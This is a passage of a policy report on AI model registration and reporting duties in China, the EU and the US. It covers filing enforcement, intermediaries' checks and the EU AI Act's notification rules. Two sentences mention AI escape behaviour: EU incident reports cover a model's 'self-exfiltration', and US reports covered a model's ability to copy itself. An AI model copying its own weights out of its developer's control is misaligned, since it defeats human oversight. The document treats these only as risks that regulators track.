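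The second phase was mainly about content. UDN's *陸網信辦再整頓AI亂象！魔改西遊記還造假災難…4.9萬帳號遭查* reports action against some 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September, in a crackdown on faked disasters, impersonation and vulgar remakes of classic novels.

Registrations rose after the campaign began, which suggests that it had some effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 46 new registrations for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert has 49 for March and April. In the first two months after the campaign began, there were 68, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), then 133, then 224. Developers who feared removal had a good reason to register, which was the lighter route. But a boom in new applications would produce the same pattern, and the notices don't give the applications' launch dates,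 which could help distinguish the two explanations.

The rise in full filings is harder to attribute to the campaign. New filings rose from 72 in March and April to 120 in May and June, but Qian estimates that a full filing usually takes two to five months, so most of the companies that finished by June must have applied before the campaign began or in its first weeks.

The CAC also penalises large companies, though not usually for a missing filing. 許's *未落實AI生成內容標識規定 國家網信辦處罰剪映、貓箱和即夢AI* reports that on 28 April 2026 the CAC announced penalties against ByteDance's video editor Jianying, companion app Maoxiang and image generator Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly. Officials summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and had the responsible staff disciplined.

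### What the checks miss

App stores and platforms can check only the products offered through them. The Interim Measures exempt uses such as in-house models, research and services offered only abroad. These have no Chinese product page on which to show a filing number, so better enforcement would not affect them.

According to Mondaq's lawyers, a major change to a product's functions or underlying model may require an amended filing or a fresh decision about which procedure applies. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists one amended filing and 133 new ones. With more than a thousand services on the list and developers releasing new versions every few months, it is hard to believe that only one changed significantly. Either the threshold for an amended filing is high or developers are ignoring the requirement. An app store wouldn't notice in either case, because the app and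 its filing number look the same after the update.

The largest gap in enforcement is downloaded weights. According to Mondaq, a company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public generally needs a full filing. Someone who downloads the same model for private use does not need to file. China has blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, since 2023, but its files are still available through mirror sites and virtual private networks. In the 2026 campaign, the CAC named open-source models as a target and reported taking down nine open-source data sets, but it did not report removals of open-source models as a separate category.

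So far the CAC has reached models that run on the phone itself, which need no server, through the phone manufacturers. In September 2026 it announced filings for on-device services from Honor, Xiaomi and the developer StepFun, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports. This approach covers models that come with the phone, but not those the owner later installs from a file.

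### Using the same method in other countries

In China, an app that generates content for the public needs a filing number. Stores can apply this rule easily because a reviewer can open the app and see what it does. The European and New York rules depend partly on training compute, which a reviewer can't see. If a chatbot in either place had no number, its developer might have broken the law, or the model might be too small to be covered. To tell which, stores would need an official list of covered models or a signed statement from each developer that its model was exempt. New York's register will list companies, so a store could use it to check the seller but not the model.

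Developers in China also have fewer ways around a refusal. Google's app store doesn't operate there, the state blocks many foreign chatbots, and an ordinary website needs its own registration number before a Chinese company may host it. In most other countries, a developer removed from an app store can send its customers to a website the same day.

Several other kinds of company stand between a developer and its users, and they differ in what they can verify.

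| Intermediary | What it can verify | What it cannot see | Simplest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The seller's account, what the app does, the number it displays | Which model the app's server calls | A website |
| Model-hosting site | The weights themselves, and so the parameter count | Training data and training compute | A torrent or the developer's own server |
| API reseller | The supplier it pays, and the model's answers | The weights, if the supplier runs the model | Direct sales |
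| Cloud marketplace | The supplier's legal identity, and often the weights | Training done elsewhere | Rented machines with the model loaded privately |

A hosting site such as Hugging Face is best placed to check a model because it holds the file. If the register included each model's hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents), the site could confirm an exact match automatically. A mismatch would prove very little, since changing a single parameter or saving the file in another format produces a different hash.

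In the formula 6*ND*, the site can read *N*, the number of parameters, from the file, but not *D*, the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about 40 times the text in the largest of the earlier worked examples. The site could therefore let small models through and ask for a registration number, or an explanation, only from people who upload very large ones. Nearly all hobbyists would be unaffected. This would work less well for a small model whose developer used a lot of computation to generate synthetic data, because that computation doesn't affect the file's size.

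API resellers sell access to many developers' models through one connection. They know which companies they pay, though the public may not. In April 2025 the reseller OpenRouter offered a model called Quasar Alpha without naming its developer, and it later turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A law could require resellers to give the regulator the supplier's name and registration number, even if the public saw only a code name. It would still be hard to confirm that the supplier was running the model it had registered. The reseller could ask the model the same test questions every week and check whether the answers changed, but a new safety filter or different settings might also change them.

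Cloud marketplaces are probably the easiest place to begin. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other companies' models through their clouds under formal contracts, mostly to business customers who care about legal risk. Adding a registration number to the listing requirements would take little work. But the same clouds also rent out plain machines on which customers can run any model. To find out what was running there, a provider would have to inspect its customers' work, which is far more intrusive than checking a catalogue.

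A determined developer can avoid all four. It can run the model on its own servers and sell access from its own site. The regulator then has to rely on payment companies, hosting firms or, if the developer is within a court's reach, a court order. The developer can also give the weights away through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. The French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a torrent link on social media. Mistral wasn't trying to hide, but its release shows how little effort this takes. Once enough people hold copies, a regulator can't withdraw the file by giving an order to a single operator.

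Sharing a model file this way doesn't mean everyone can run it. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and needs several expensive chips to run at a useful speed. Most people would use such a model through a company that had downloaded it and put it online. That company has customers, suppliers and perhaps an app. A regulator could require it to display a filing number, as the CAC does, or require its business customers to ask for one, as McKernon and colleagues propose.

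## The European Union's notification duty for the largest models

China's filing duty depends on who can use a service. The European Union's depends mainly on how much computation goes into a model, so a developer can owe the European Commission a notice before there is anything for the public to use. Far fewer developers owe one, though. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the duty to notify applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. (A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.)

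Providers of ordinary general-purpose models do not have to notify anyone. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says they must instead produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. They must also give documentation to companies that build products on the model. The compute threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times the usual threshold for a general-purpose model, so providers of a wide range of models have no duty to notify. The notification duty therefore does not give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, a register of general-purpose models, and the office has to find most of them by the same means as anyone else.

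### How a model enters the strictest class

Article 51 makes capability the legal test, and exceeding the 10^25 FLOP threshold is only evidence of it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to prove that the model doesn't belong in the class.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these articles, and their annex describes how to count operations. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the articles authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

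The count is cumulative, so it includes compute used for fine-tuning and other training after the main run. A provider can leave out the compute it uses for safety evaluations, for failed experiments that only taught its staff something, and for auxiliary models such as reward models, which score the main model's answers during training.

The guidelines also define a model broadly. Its life begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. A company that releases an improved version every few months from one pre-training run may therefore need to notify only once, and one notice could stand behind several product names. China's public list has much the same weakness. (A separate rule, with a high bar of its own, applies to companies that modify someone else's model.)

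The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission does not treat them as a fixed level. The compute threshold, however, is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. A training run just above that figure was close to the frontier when legislators chose it but is well behind now, so the presumption covers more and more models that probably lack high-impact capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm, and its overview of the obligations describes the threshold as under review. The European Commission (2025) published Erben and colleagues' study of compute thresholds alongside five others, some of which explore alternatives such as testing directly for high-impact capabilities or measuring how many people a model reaches.

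### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 requires a provider to notify "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* page incorporates the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amending law, and labels the passages it changed. None are labelled in this article, so the procedure is still the one that legislators adopted in 2024.

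The early starting point is based on the assumption that companies can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112* (a recital is an explanatory passage before a law's articles), they can know this because large training runs take considerable planning and companies reserve the machines in advance. Under the guidelines, the provider estimates its cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start. If it is below, the provider has to keep watching its actual and expected use, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify when it sees that the model will cross the threshold.

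Without this rule, the notice would often arrive too late to be of much use. A cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 needs about 18 days to pass 10^25 operations, but one with 100,000 of the same chips would need only about three. If the two weeks began only when training passed the threshold, a developer with the larger cluster could wait until the deadline to notify the Commission and by then have used more than five times the threshold. Because the two weeks run from the estimate instead, the Commission should be notified around the time training starts.

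A developer could argue that it has no duty to notify before or during training because it isn't yet a provider. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission would presumably answer that this reading makes no sense of Recital 112, under which companies are expected to notify before training ends. That seems the better argument, but recitals help to interpret a law and aren't binding by themselves, and only the Court could settle the point.

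Whether the duty applies also depends on what the developer intends to do with the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A laboratory that trains a model for its own staff, and has no plan to sell it in Europe, therefore seems to have no duty to notify.

However, the same FAQ treats an in-house model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that checked every answer of a public chatbot would probably count as on the market, but one that only helped researchers design the next model probably would not, even if it were the company's most capable model.

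### Arguing against the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The natural argument is that the model is far less capable than the most advanced models, which the provider can support with benchmark scores or, if training has not finished, with forecasts from smaller models. The guidelines strongly advise adding anything else that bears on capability, including the architecture, the number of parameters, how the provider prepared the data, the training techniques and which tools the model will use. A provider that contests its classification therefore gives the Commission much more information than one that accepts it.

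The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 and what else is known about its abilities. It accepts the argument about capabilities only if the evidence manifestly calls the presumption into question. It will not accept the argument that a company's safeguards have removed the risk. In its view, a model that needs safeguards against systemic risk has that risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider complies.

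A provider that contests the classification must still meet its duties while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties count from the moment the model met the condition. Before rejecting them, the Commission sends the provider a draft of the decision, and the provider can see the file and has a right to reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision turns out to have been badly incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

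As long as the threshold stays at 10^25, this procedure is the only way to exempt a model that has crossed it but is no longer among the most advanced. Each exemption requires a file of evidence and a reasoned decision. The AI Office could manage this for a handful of models a year, but doing it for fifty would be a poor use of its time.

### Models that nobody notified

The Commission can also place a model in the class without a notification from its provider. If the provider should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify.

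The Commission can also classify a model that has not crossed the threshold, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, data, benchmark results and reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach. The provider of a model below the threshold has broken no rule, and its duties begin only when it learns of the decision.

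DeepSeek's V3 model shows why this power is needed. By the company's own account, V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is a third of the threshold, though many people at the time compared the model with the best American ones. Efficient developers will keep producing models like it, and the presumption will not require notice for any of those models.

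The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model, because Article 52 provides only that it "may" do so. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

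A provider must wait six months after such a designation before requesting a reassessment, and another six months after each refusal. Each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Six months is a long time in this field, and by then some providers may find it easier to retire the model than to contest the designation.

All of this assumes that the Commission knows about the model. Article 52 applies when the Commission "becomes aware" of a model, but it doesn't set out a way to search for one. In the summer of 2026 the Commission opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. Customers and competitors can only complain about models they know about. An employee can report a model that nobody outside the company has heard of, but there may be no breach to report if the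 model has never been on the market.

The AI Office is better placed when a model is public but its provider claims it is below the threshold. The office can request the technical documentation, which covers the architecture, training data and computing resources, and calculate the training compute on its own.

### What the AI Office receives

A notification is short. It must contain the estimated training compute to two significant figures (the guidelines' example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and a description of how the provider arrived at the estimate. It does not have to include test results, an account officials could use to try the model, or a description of the training data unless the provider is contesting its classification. A Chinese filing gives officials far more information, but much later in the model's development.

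The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives instructions for submitting other documents to the AI Office through its secure platform, EU SEND. The table also includes the technical documentation, which providers submit only when officials ask for it.

| Document | Who owes it | When the AI Office gets it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross | Compute estimate and method |
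| Technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones | On request | Architecture, training process, data, computing resources, energy use |
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the Code of Practice with a systemic-risk model | Soon after the company adopts it | The company's general method for judging and reducing risks |
| Model Report | The same signatories | Normally by the time the model goes on the market | How the company applied that method to one model |
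| Compliance report | Providers that have not signed the Code | No fixed date in the guidelines | What they do instead, and why it satisfies the Act |
| Serious-incident report | All providers of systemic-risk models | Without undue delay | What happened and what the provider did about it |

Most of the substantive information is in the Model Report, which comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. In the report, a signatory describes the model and its capabilities, sets out how it assessed each systemic risk and what safeguards it added, includes any reports from outside evaluators, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version.

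For a model that takes several months to train and test, the AI Office might therefore receive a number at the start and no detailed account until release. The guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training to fill this gap, but how much officials learn depends on what the company chooses to tell them.

Incident reports can also be revealing, because the guidelines interpret "serious incident" broadly. The term covers serious security breaches involving the model, including theft of its parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which the model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

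### Confidentiality and the public list

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. In the Act's 2024 wording, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this duty covers the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved", so it should bind outside experts as well as officials. It protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The only exceptions are those in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which allows disclosure for purposes such as journalism and exposing wrongdoing. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the amended chapter, shows that the same protection applies to the risk documentation that providers of systemic-risk models hand over.

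Officials must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, according to SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Deleting source code is sensible, but deleting old notifications from a register would make it harder for officials to check a company's later estimates.

Under a later paragraph of *Article 78*, the Commission and the member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a strict enough confidentiality agreement with those regulators. The EU could then compare the notices it receives with similar ones that another government receives about the same model. The article also leaves in place the authorities' power to exchange warnings and any duty to provide information under criminal law.

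Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The provision sets no date for the first list and doesn't specify what an entry should contain, so a list of names alone would satisfy it.

The trade-secret limit matters most for models that their developers have not announced. Because developers must notify the Commission before training, it can know about a model months before customers and competitors do, and the developer could plausibly argue that the model's existence or training compute is a business secret. Once a model is on sale, its name is no longer secret. The list will therefore probably include only public models and be of little help in finding undisclosed ones.

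It is not clear whether the Commission has published the list. Its overview of the obligations, its *General FAQ* and its page on submitting documents don't include a list, the number of models that providers have notified, or the name of any model that the Commission has designated. Outsiders can estimate which models have passed the 10^25 threshold, but they can't tell from this which providers sent a notice, so they can't measure compliance with Article 52 until the Commission publishes either the list or the number of notified models.

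### The record since August 2025

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. A company that was already training or planning a systemic-risk model for release after that date had two weeks to notify the Commission. During the first year, the Commission could decide on a provider's arguments and designate models, but it could not impose fines.

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines apply this deadline to the model's whole life, which they define to include later training by the same provider. The later deadline applies, for example, to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 after using about four times the threshold amount of training compute. A provider that keeps updating an old model therefore has a reason to describe each new version as the same model.

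The EU published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (roughly, "The European AI Act enters the test of practical enforcement", 2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. The Commission supervises signatories more lightly, concentrating on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine.

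In the first year, the AI Office relied on talks with providers. The European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and expects them to continue. They had mixed results. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for MLex in March, quotes an official's complaint that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including through the compulsory summary of their training data. The duties were already in force, but the companies most able to meet them were apparently in no hurry while there was no penalty.

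The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines.

The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds 500 million euros. A company with sales of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million, while a start-up that has raised a billion but sold nothing could be fined at most 15 million, probably much less than the cost of its training run. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider whose honest estimate turned out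 slightly low should not be fined. The Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, which the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date seems more reliable because Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, is more likely to have seen the letters, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

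According to Mondaq, there were two sets. One covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission has not named the recipients of either set. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk.

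The letters to the 30 companies suggest how the AI Office finds providers that owe no notification. Providers must publish the training summary, so officials can check whether a known model has one and write to the company if it doesn't. This works for any model that people can buy or download, without a register or an estimate of compute, but it cannot work for a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

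By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48 gives the number of companies as more than 30 but says the questions were about safety and security. That doesn't quite match Mondaq's account, and Arab48 may have merged the two sets of letters. It also notes that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. No fine for a missed notification seems to have become public. The AI Office has been preparing to test models more closely, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

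### Developers outside the EU that have not signed the Code

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 52, because the duty to notify comes directly from the Act. The Code offers a way to demonstrate compliance with the duties on documentation and risk. The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. A provider can do this through a programming interface, a download or a physical copy, and a free release also counts if the company makes it in the course of a commercial activity. A Chinese developer that sells German customers access to a model above 10^25 FLOP must therefore give the same notice as OpenAI.

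A provider that doesn't sign the Code may have more contact with the AI Office. It has to report what it does to comply and explain why that is enough, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's point by point. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how the provider works.

According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), AI companies spread their operations across jurisdictions to exploit differences in the law, but the Act's broad scope limits what they can gain. A company gains nothing by moving its head office or data centre, but it can avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe and giving up the European market. A company might accept that loss for one model, as Meta did in 2024 when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded developers in the EU.

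Enforcing the duty is harder than establishing jurisdiction. The EU can collect a fine from a company with European customers and a subsidiary in Dublin, because the company has assets in the EU. A company that offers a model from abroad, with no staff or bank account in the EU, could ignore the letter and the fine. Article 54 requires such a company to appoint a representative in the EU before it enters the market, but a company that has not notified the Commission may well not have appointed a representative either. The Commission could then ask for the model's withdrawal. This would have an effect if European resellers and cloud companies offered the model, but it would not remove weights that people had already downloaded.

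The August 2026 requests also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48, which is some evidence that the rules reach foreign providers in practice. The companies have reason to answer carefully, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, separately from any fine for the original breach. A developer that failed to notify a model and then understated its compute in reply to a formal request would risk two fines. But the accounts of the requests mention training summaries, copyright and security, not missed notifications. It remains untested whether the Commission would designate a foreign model that nobody had notified and make its provider comply.

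## US federal reporting from 2023 to 2026

For about a year, the United States also required AI developers to report to the government based on training compute, with a threshold ten times the European Union's. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made it a permanent rule. Since then, federal officials have relied on developers to show them their models voluntarily.

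### The duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or had shown that it meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term covered general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

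Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid the duty by switching to simpler arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the lower threshold could cover models that the general one missed. The start-up EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024. That was ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

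A company had to report any training that was under way or planned, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how it protected the training and the weights from theft and sabotage. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its planned guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

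Unlike the Chinese rules, and probably the European ones, the order covered models that a laboratory kept for its own staff.

The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 of the H100 chips in the earlier examples. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass the general model threshold in

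$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

which is about 29 days. With both kinds of report, officials could check one against the other. If a company reported a cluster but no large model, they could ask what the machines were doing.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Using it meant that the administration did not need a new law from Congress, but also that the next president could end the reporting duty by signing an order. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that the order relied on a Cold War defence law while also addressing discrimination and job losses. The reporting section dealt with security, which made it easier to defend, and the duty seems to have ended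 before any court had to rule on this use of the Act.

### The first reports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which normally handles export controls, sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. Three days later the White House announced that developers were starting to report. According to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, a department spokesperson declined to name the companies.

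Little more has become public. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what companies tell them in these surveys unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. That September, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, which is the best indication of the duty's reach. The range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS added that the model threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use, so the first answers probably concerned plans and data centres more than finished models.

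The survey was limited as a way of finding unknown models because BIS chose the recipients, and a developer that officials had never heard of would not have received it.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to replace the one-off survey with regular reports that developers would have to initiate. It published the draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. Its accompanying press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes the January survey as a pilot.

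The draft applied to "covered U.S. persons", which meant American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and any individual in the country. Universities and non-profit groups counted too. A foreign company that rented American machines from abroad would have been outside this definition. The department had proposed a separate rule for that case in January 2024, requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

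The procedure had several steps:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, a developer would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
2. BIS would send questions on the subjects listed in the executive order, and could add others about safety or national security. The developer would have 30 days to answer.
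3. If an answer was incomplete, the developer would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A developer with nothing new to report would confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The last step would have helped enforcement, because a company that quietly resumed large training runs would have had to send a false statement, which is easier to punish than silence. Wilfully refusing to answer a survey under the Defense Production Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A large AI company could easily afford the fine, but the prison term would presumably concern its executives.

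The quarterly timetable could have allowed a training run to finish before it was reported. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run immediately would not have had to notify BIS until 15 July, and on the smallest reportable cluster the run could have finished in mid-May. The EU's two-week deadline is better on this point. Still, developers usually plan large runs well over three months ahead, so an honest developer would normally have notified BIS before the run began.

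BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster. Machines would no longer have to be in the same data centre, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by spreading them over several buildings. The required connection speed between them would rise from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Biological models would get a separate survey. The draft did not make clear whether several runs on the same model would count together, as they do in the EU.

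BIS called the information it was asking for "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act's secrecy rule would have applied to everything developers submitted. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies, which is little work for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

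Industry groups had already objected to the duty in January, arguing that government review would slow innovation. That would be a good argument against licensing, but the order required only notification. Security is a more serious worry, because one office would hold details of how every leading laboratory protects its models.

Others thought the draft asked for too little. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, recommended more detail on red-team tests, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and a register of large collections of chips. Of these, the employee channel, like the EU's whistleblower tool, would have helped most to reveal unreported training runs.

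### How the duty ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. BIS had not issued a final rule by then and does not seem to have issued one since. The online archive AGORA lists the rule only as a proposal, though its summary is based on a copy from November 2024. The rule's title also appears in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), an Export Compliance Daily article about the agency's plans that September. The rule's formal status is therefore uncertain, but the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

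The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left in place the legal power to collect them, which comes from the Defense Production Act. Congress has to renew the Act from time to time. While the relevant section is in force, a president could order another compulsory survey without new legislation.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

A separate, voluntary testing arrangement continued after the change of government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. The early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. By May 2026, CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations.

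That is a lot of work for such a small office, but the number cannot show which models companies chose not to submit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the tests.

The office has since become less stable. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published that November, the center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress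 began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the center's findings, while others hope the closer connection will bring it more money and influence.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that made the voluntary approach more formal. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order was much weaker. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, but the administration dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days. Some in the industry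 had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up the system. They had to develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and decide what result would make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

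A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power grid operators, which use it early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. A developer could offer officials only two days of access and still be within the framework.

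Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not require notice either. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order nevertheless creates a lasting system for reviewing models before release. A later government could make that review compulsory, but it would need legal authority from another source.

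Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't train their models to pass it, but outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no independent check. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the work, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both suggestions seem reasonable, since these centres already do classified work for the Defense Department.

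### After the August deadline

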